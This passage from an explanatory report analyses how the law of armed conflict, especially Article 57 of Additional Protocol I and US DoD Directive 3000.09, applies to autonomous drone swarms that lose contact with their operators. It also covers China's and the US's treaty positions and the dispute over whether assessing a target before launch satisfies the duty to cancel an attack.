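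This duty does not rule out every strike that would kill a civilian. The driver of the delivery van beside the radar is a civilian, but an attacker might lawfully conclude that one death is not excessive compared with destroying an important air-defence site. The case against striking would be much clearer if the van were a bus with fifty passengers, or if the soldiers had left and a medical team had moved into the building.

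China joined the Protocol in 1983 with a single reservation, about cooperation on extradition, so Article 57 binds it in full. But the Protocol covers only international conflicts and struggles for self-determination, and Beijing, which regards Taiwan as part of China, could argue that a war over the island was neither. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty would not automatically govern fighting between Chinese and American forces. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty to cancel or suspend an attack part of customary law, which binds states in both international and civil wars, whether or not they have joined the treaty.

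Lawyers disagree about whether a decision made before launch can satisfy this duty. Some say it can, citing the words "becomes apparent". They argue that if jamming hides the bus from everyone who could stop the attack, its presence has not become apparent to them, and they have not broken the rule. They also point out that armed forces already use weapons that nobody can call back. An older cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour towards a target 900 kilometres away is beyond recall for an hour, which is longer than the communication losses in the examples here. On this view, the attacker meets the duty by checking the target carefully before launch and programming the drones to stop the attack when their sensors detect certain changes.

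Their opponents answer that an attacker should not escape the duty to cancel an attack by choosing a weapon that cannot be stopped. Article 57 also requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. If a relay or a later attack could feasibly keep a person in control, choosing a swarm that nobody can reach may break the law. The ICRC's 1987 commentary adds that the duty to cancel applies above all to those who carry out an attack. In a swarm without a link, no person is carrying out the attack by the time the drones reach the target.

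Part of the dispute is about what counts as one attack. If the whole mission is a single attack, one assessment before launch might cover it. If each strike is a separate attack, a person has to assess every one, which nobody can do in advance for launchers whose positions are unknown. The two readings lead to nearly the same result for the forty drones and the radar, since there is one target and a person has examined it, but to very different results for a swarm that hunts across 300 square kilometres for two hours.

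Suppose a drone's camera records the bus clearly, but the software's confidence falls just below the threshold for stopping the attack. No one knows what the camera recorded, so it is hard to argue that the bus has "become apparent" to anyone in the ordinary sense. Yet a pilot who saw the same image would have to act on it. In the drone's case, the attacker's best defence is evidence that people tested the threshold properly before they sent the swarm.

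A defender who puts a radar beside a block of flats to shield the radar breaks the Protocol, but Article 51 still requires the attacker to take all the precautions in Article 57 to protect the residents. This further weakens the cheap-defence argument in towns, because an attacker cannot cite the enemy's use of human shields as a reason to take less care.

In 2021 the ICRC recommended new international rules that would limit the targets, duration and area of autonomous attacks and require that a person be able to intervene and switch the weapon off. According to a 2023 statement by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, China was among the states that had consistently resisted calls for a new binding treaty at the UN talks on such weapons. In 2018, however, China's delegation had supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined very narrowly.

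### The US rule on lost communications

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reissued a policy first published in 2012. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to have a safeguard so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not "autonomously select and engage" individual targets or specific target groups that nobody had previously selected. This is close to the principle that losing contact should never expand what a swarm may do.

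The 2023 directive cancelled the 2012 text, so the old wording is useful here as an example of such a rule but is not in itself proof of current US policy. The rule also covered only *semi-autonomous* weapons, for which a person selects the targets. The directive treats autonomous weapons separately, and Human Rights Watch (2023) gives the 2012 definition of one as a weapon that, after activation, can choose and attack targets without further input from a "human operator". The Pentagon did not ban these weapons, but it required most of them to pass a review by senior officials and required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That standard is looser than the human on the loop that Defense One described in its report on the CODE trials, because a commander could exercise judgement before launch.

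The 2023 version kept the definition but replaced "human operator" with "operator", which it defined as a person. It also kept "communications degradation" in its list of possible causes of failure, as Human Rights Watch notes. The Pentagon therefore still treats a lost link as a hazard that designers must plan for. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called for transparent reviews and limited use of the waivers that let officials skip them. Pentagon policy sets the rules for both, so a later administration can change them without a vote in Congress.

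Breaking Defense reported that, under a 2023 addition, some systems defending unmanned vehicles no longer need senior review, as long as they target equipment and not people. A drone in a swarm might qualify if it shoots down an interceptor sent after it. But the exemption is for "operator-supervised" weapons, and it is hard to see how an operator could supervise one after jamming has cut the link.

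The 2012 rule would have allowed the forty drones to attack the radar after losing contact, because a person had selected it. If they found that radar gone and another one transmitting 3 kilometres away, they could not have attacked the second one unless a person had selected it too, individually or as part of a specific group. A commander might try to get around this by selecting "all air-defence radars on the coast" before launch. That could be a specific target group or only a description for the software to match, and Zhao and Su leave the same problem open when they write about authority given beforehand.
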